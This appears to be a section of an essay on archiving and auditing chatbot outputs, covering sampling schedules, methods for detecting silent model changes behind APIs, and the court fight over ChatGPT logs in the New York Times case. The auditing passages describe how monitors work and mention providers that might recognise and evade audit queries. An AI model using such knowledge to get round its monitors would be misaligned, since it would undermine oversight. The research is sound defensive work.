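Some faults affect only some requests. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. At the worst point they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, so a single capture would probably have missed them even then.

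Early monitoring projects already varied their schedules. *ChatLog* (2023) collected ChatGPT's responses both monthly and daily. Hourly collection can date a change much more precisely. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to reject very short outputs from its GPT-4.1 models on one outside service.

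An archive can collect answers more often without asking more questions in total. Instead of asking 1,000 questions every four weeks, it could ask a different 250 each week and return to each group after four weeks. One week's answers wouldn't reliably reveal a rise in refusals from 2% to 4%, but the archive could pool the weeks before a suspected change and compare them with the pooled weeks after it. It should have an independent reason for choosing the date, such as a news report. If it tests every possible date and reports only the one with the largest difference, it is again selecting one result from many tests.

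The order of the questions matters too, because the system can change during a long round. If a round lasts ten days and the system changes on the fifth, an archive that works through its categories in a fixed order might conclude that behaviour had changed only in the later ones. Asking the questions in random order spreads the effect over all the categories.

### Models that change without notice

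Other researchers try to detect whether the model behind an API has changed, without studying the effects of the change. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected outputs from an API and from a trusted copy of the model, and compared them position by position. If the API serves the same model, its outputs should resemble the copy's outputs about as closely as they resemble one another.

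A summer 2024 test of 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models found that 11 produced a different distribution of outputs from the weights Meta had released. With a 5% false-positive rate, the test would have flagged only one or two if every service had used those weights faithfully. An archive can use the same method to compare a service's outputs with its earlier ones. In simulations with about ten outputs per prompt, the test typically caught changes such as compressed weights about 77% of the time.

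Later methods are harder to evade or cheaper to run. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also compares an API with a trusted copy, but avoids query patterns that a dishonest provider could recognise and treat differently. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that sends the single letter "x" every hour and asks for one token, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. At GPT-4.1's prices this would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test on the same schedule. In more than four months of monitoring 189 API services, it found 37 suspected changes. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers' models, supplied the probabilities it needs.

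In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement. They look for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely, so the answer varies even at temperature zero. A tiny change in the model usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. They checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

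These methods are sensitive enough to flag changes that have no practical importance. The probability method can detect a single step of further training, but it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass applies only to the samples tested and doesn't certify that the reseller is honest.

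Such a monitor would be most useful to an archive as a trigger. It could run every hour for very little money, and when it raised an alarm, the archive would run the full prompt set an extra time to check whether the answers people care about had changed.

The fourth premise therefore holds for rates and other summaries of many answers, if the archive keeps its method constant and saves the result for each question. An outside archive can often show that a system's behaviour changed and roughly when, but it usually needs the provider to confirm the cause. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about changes they had detected in 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details.

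## Who holds the records and who may read them

The fifth premise is that someone independent of an AI provider can make captures and read them, as the Michigan librarians could without the candidates' cooperation. This premise mostly holds for elicited outputs, since anyone with an account can ask a chatbot questions. Deployed outputs are much harder to reach, because they are stored on the provider's servers and contain users' private words.

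### Publishers that turn crawlers away

Even public pages are not always open to archives. A website can list unwelcome crawlers in a file called robots.txt, which works only if they comply, or its server can refuse their requests. By the end of 2023, 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking crawlers from the AI company OpenAI, according to a survey cited in PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

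Some news publishers are acting against web archives because an AI company can get articles from an archive instead of the publisher. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court brief, describes training the company's models on a filtered version of Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public collection of billions of web pages. In April 2026 a trade body for news publishers demanded that Common Crawl stop enabling unauthorised use of its members' work. The New York Times and some other newspapers now also restrict the Internet Archive's crawlers.

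A chatbot provider could similarly close an archivist's account or forbid automated questions in its terms of service. But an archivist whose requests fail at least knows there is a gap and can record its date and reason, whereas someone who has never seen a provider's logs can't tell what is missing from them.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The longest public dispute over such logs began in December 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying its articles. About a dozen similar cases joined it in April 2025 before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, as Hendrix (2026) describes in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The central question is whether training models on copyrighted work is fair use, an exception in American law that permits some unlicensed copying. The publishers also say that ChatGPT repeats their articles to users, and the logs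 could show how often.

OpenAI was not keeping all of those logs. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make it save conversations containing their content, and OpenAI replied that it had no technology to identify them. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who oversees the exchange of evidence, was concerned that users might delete the most relevant conversations. *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), an order of 16 May, repeats her example of a user who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall and might erase the evidence after hearing about the lawsuit.

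Three days earlier, Wang had told the company to start keeping any output logs it would normally delete, and to store them separately. These included conversations that users had asked OpenAI to erase. OpenAI objected that the publishers were disregarding its users' privacy on the basis of speculation. Its duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September.

The two sides also had to agree on how many logs the publishers could read. The publishers first asked for 1.4 billion, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. By July 2025 they wanted 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million and promised to remove personal details. The publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more.

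In October OpenAI offered instead to search the 20 million conversations for terms connected with the publishers' works and hand over only the matches, which it said would protect users better. The next day the publishers asked the court for the whole sample.

Filtering would have exposed fewer private conversations, but OpenAI would have chosen how to search, and the publishers couldn't have checked what the search missed. A search for a newspaper's name, for instance, would miss a copied paragraph that leaves out the name. The matches alone also wouldn't show how common copying is or what else people use ChatGPT for, which matters to a fair use defence.

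Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on 7 November 2025. In a letter a week later, OpenAI (2025) asked to discuss narrowing the logs by relevance and said de-identification would take until the end of the month. The publishers, who file as the News Plaintiffs (2025), called the privacy concern a pretext. Wang refused to reconsider. By December, Wang had also ordered OpenAI to give the sample to the authors in a parallel case, as OpenAI (2025) noted in its appeal to Stein.

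Stein upheld both orders on 5 January 2026. According to the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, Stein found that the smaller sample, the de-identification and a protective order limiting the use of the logs gave users enough protection. OpenAI had compared the logs to wiretaps, but Stein pointed out that users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. The court didn't have to choose the least burdensome method. Even conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles could help OpenAI argue fair use.

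Two months later, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, containing 78 million and 10 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block the repetition of protected text. They are therefore useful for studying the unfiltered system, but pooling them with the 20 million would mix two different versions of the service.

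### Findings, allegations and denials

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for how it had handled the evidence. Their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026) quotes Wang's orders and hearing transcripts, but most of its accusations are not court findings.

| Subject | What Wang had said or found | What the publishers allege |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Compliance with the preservation order was "an ongoing issue" | OpenAI kept deleting logs, including over a million chosen for the sample |
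| Substitution | No finding quoted in the motion | OpenAI replaced 10% of the sample with other logs |
| Redaction | The first version of the sample was "unusable" | The later version still hides some of the publishers' names and web domains |
| Ability to search | OpenAI's witness was poorly prepared, and its lawyers' objections obstructed the questioning | OpenAI hid its search tools and a store of 78 million de-identified chats |

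The redactions are the best-documented problem. OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in it. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the number "mind boggling". OpenAI produced a less redacted version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

The 10% figure for substituted logs is doubtful. The motion accounts for just over a million logs lost to deletion (5%) and another 731,402 lost to a "processing error", a total of about 1.7 million, or nearly 9%, but elsewhere it refers to "over two million". The public version also blacks out much of the testimony the publishers rely on, so outsiders can't check their reading of it.

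OpenAI denies misconduct. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports the company's claim that the publishers want an "end run around proving their case". OpenAI says it spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. It also calls the disputed conduct routine for a heavily contested case, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026).

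The sanctions motion was still pending in September, when both sides asked Stein to decide central parts of the case without a trial. Stein had not ruled on those requests by 11 November, when Hendrix described the case.

### What 24 matches can show

OpenAI reported in September that its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations, or 0.00012%. Experts for The New York Times and the Daily News group put the rate at 0.00011%. OpenAI relied on the sample again in October, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI had tried to hand over only the search matches, but it now needs the complete sample to calculate a rate.

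The substituted logs could have seriously distorted the estimate of a rare behaviour, but they probably didn't hide a common one. If the 1.7 million original conversations had contained verbatim copies ten times as often as the rest, the expert would have found about 43 instances instead of 24. To raise the overall rate to even one in 1,000, more than one in 90 of the lost conversations would have needed to contain a copy.

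Redaction may have mattered more, since it affected the whole sample. A search for verbatim text can miss a copied sentence if software has removed a name from the middle of it. The longest copied passages the experts identified had only 29 and 43 words, so a few redactions could have hidden a match. OpenAI or a neutral expert could measure the effect by running the same search on a few thousand original conversations and their redacted versions, then counting the matches lost.

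The 24 instances also don't cover everything in dispute. The sample left out temporary, deleted and business chats, according to Anderson Kill. A count of verbatim passages omits close summaries, and the publishers also object to answers that ChatGPT based on articles it had just retrieved from the web. The reported rate is tiny, but OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations, and at that rate 10 billion would contain about 12,000 instances.

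A sample of 120 million would have helped with finer questions, such as whether copying became rarer. At the same rate, it would have contained about 144 instances, or six for each of the 24 months the publishers had asked about. The smaller sample averages one a month, which is far too few to show such a change.

The most useful lesson for an archivist is to control what happens to logs between selection and delivery. The archivists who sampled the FBI's files watched staff fetch each one and had a fixed rule for replacing any that were missing. In the ChatGPT case, OpenAI retrieved the logs, replaced the missing ones and redacted them all, while the publishers saw only the result. An auditor should have the selected logs copied to separate storage on the day they are chosen, with a written rule for replacing missing ones. Both sides should also test the redaction software on a small batch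 first. In the ChatGPT case, such a test could have revealed the problem with the redactions before OpenAI had made 19 billion of them.

### Private words after the names are gone

De-identification usually removes names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, but a conversation can identify someone without any of these. If a user says she is the only vet on a small island and asks how to leave a violent husband, many neighbours would recognise her.

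In 2006, AOL released about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 people. It had replaced their names with numbers but kept each person's searches together, and reporters from The New York Times identified one woman from her searches about her town, her surname and her health. Chatbot conversations probably carry a greater risk of identification, because people often explain their circumstances at length.

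Keeping conversations separate instead of grouping them by user would reduce the risk, but researchers could then no longer measure how many people had a certain problem, only how many conversations mentioned it. Heavier redaction would also make some errors impossible to check. If software removes every place name, for example, nobody can tell whether a chatbot sent voters to the wrong polling station.

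Different readers need different levels of redaction, so an archive could keep one protected original and make different versions from it. An election researcher might see place names but no medical details, and a health researcher the reverse. The archive would have to prevent anyone from combining the two versions and have people check a random sample of the software's redactions.

The protective order in the ChatGPT case adds another safeguard by restricting who may use the logs and for what purpose. Lawyers and their experts can study the sample for the lawsuit, but it remains closed to the public, including historians.

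### Shared chats in a public archive

404 Media reported that the Internet Archive held 130,000 or more shared chatbot conversations. These were easier to obtain because a crawler can follow the link to a shared chat if it appears on a forum or another public page. Anyone who has the link can also submit it to the Wayback Machine.

Users who share chats consent to some disclosure, but probably not always to letting anyone read them. Someone who sends a link to a colleague may think of it as a private message, even though anyone who obtains the link can read the chat. In 2025 OpenAI briefly offered a checkbox that let users make a shared chat visible to search engines, then withdrew it after conversations with personal details appeared in search results. Ticking the box was a clearer choice to make a chat public than creating a link, though many users may still have misunderstood it.

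Deleting the link to a conversation closes the provider's copy but not one that an archive has already made. To have that copy removed, the user would have to know about it and ask the archive. The user may also have pasted in details about other people, such as a patient or an employee, who may never learn that the conversation exists.

An archive could reduce the harm without deleting everything. It could take the captures out of public search, contact users where possible, and open the text only to approved researchers. If someone asks for removal, the archive could delete the text but record that it had removed one capture from a given month, so that later readers would know how much is missing.

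Even with everyone's permission, these shared chats would be a poor basis for estimating how a chatbot usually behaves. People share answers that are funny, impressive, useful or shocking, and a crawler finds mainly the links that somebody posted in public, so the archive will rarely include a brief request to correct an email. Auditors can still use shared chats to identify failures worth looking for in a representative sample.

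### What the law requires people to keep

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, scores credit or marks exams. The provider must build the system to record events automatically throughout its life. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

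An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A general chatbot that answers a voter's question will normally fall outside both groups.

Even when the duties apply, they won't create a public archive. They are meant to help providers, users and regulators find risks and monitor the system, and a log of events need not contain every word of an exchange. Regulators can demand the logs from a provider, but the Act gives librarians and historians no similar right. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, since Anthropic did not discover a January security incident in its stored transcripts until August. The Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, so an auditor in 2035 might find a detailed description of a system but none of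 its outputs.

European data protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, but makes an exception, with safeguards, for archiving in the public interest. A public archive with a legal mandate would be better placed to use that exception than a company that prefers to keep everything.

Public-records laws cover a much smaller group of users but can open their conversations to outsiders. In the United States, federal records include information in any form that an agency makes or receives in its public business and that is worth preserving. If an official asks a chatbot to draft a regulation, the exchange can meet that definition, but a purely personal exchange wouldn't.

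Federal employees who send official messages from a private account must copy them to an official account within 20 days. But that rule covers messages between individuals, so it may not apply to a conversation with a chatbot, even when the general duty to keep records does. An agency could avoid the uncertainty by requiring staff to use an official account that saves every exchange.

Journalists have already used such laws to obtain ChatGPT records. In 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to get some of the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. His questions included why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Reporters in Washington State got thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations from city governments.

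A complete set of one office's exchanges, like a complete set of appeal files, would support valid statistics about that office but not about the public.

### Four ways to give access

Lawsuits and records requests give access to only some logs, usually case by case. Regular auditing needs a standing arrangement for access, and the main options differ in who controls the logs.

| Arrangement | Who draws the sample | Who can read the text | Main weakness |
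|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-run analysis | The provider | The provider's staff or its model | Outsiders can't check what the provider left out |
| Secure reading room | An outside researcher, if the rules allow it | The researcher, on controlled computers | Whoever runs the room can obstruct the work |
| Delayed opening | An archive, soon after the exchanges take place | Approved readers at first, the public decades later | The public can't correct current faults |
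| Independent custodian | The custodian | Researchers whom it approves | It needs money, legal powers and strong security |

Providers already analyse their own logs, and this approach exposes the fewest conversations to outsiders. It works well for broad questions about how people use AI, where the provider has little reason to hide the answer. It was not enough when OpenAI offered to search its own logs for the publishers' articles, because OpenAI had a stake in the result.

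The lawsuit also tested something like a secure reading room. In 2024 OpenAI let the publishers inspect its training data on laptops it provided in a single room in San Francisco. The News Plaintiffs reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said OpenAI refused to install some of their software and stopped some of their searches. OpenAI's engineers later erased programs and search results from one machine, which OpenAI blamed on a configuration change the publishers had requested. Whoever was at fault, researchers in a provider's room depend on the provider's engineers, so a university or statistical office would be a better host.

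The United States releases individual census records after 72 years, when most of the adults in them have died. A similar delay would suit a small random sample of conversations kept for historians, though the archive would have to collect the sample now and protect it for decades. The delayed release would not help a voter who gets the wrong polling place from an AI system this year.

An independent custodian, such as a national library, could combine a secure reading room with delayed public access. Each month the provider would send it a list of anonymous log numbers. The custodian would pick some at random, and the provider would have to send it copies of those conversations the same day. Users could opt out, but the custodian would count the opt-outs so that readers knew how much of the traffic was missing. Approved researchers could read the sample immediately, under rules on what they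 may publish.

The burden of preparing the logs need not be prohibitive. One OpenAI engineer estimated that de-identifying 20 million conversations would take one person three to four weeks, working on it a fifth of the time. That estimate excludes checking the results and the cost of computing, which is redacted in the public filing. A monthly sample of 10,000 conversations would be 1/2,000 of that size.

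The custodian would also become a target for theft and court orders. It should therefore hold a modest sample of the logs instead of a full copy, and the law that creates it should specify who can demand access.

The custodian would still have to trust the provider's list. It could test the list by asking volunteers to hold conversations through their own accounts, then checking whether those conversations appeared. If 300 randomly timed conversations all appeared, the custodian could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of conversations like them were missing. The test works only if the provider can't recognise the volunteers, and it can't detect the removal of conversations that the volunteers would never have, such as those in which a model helped somebody commit a crime.
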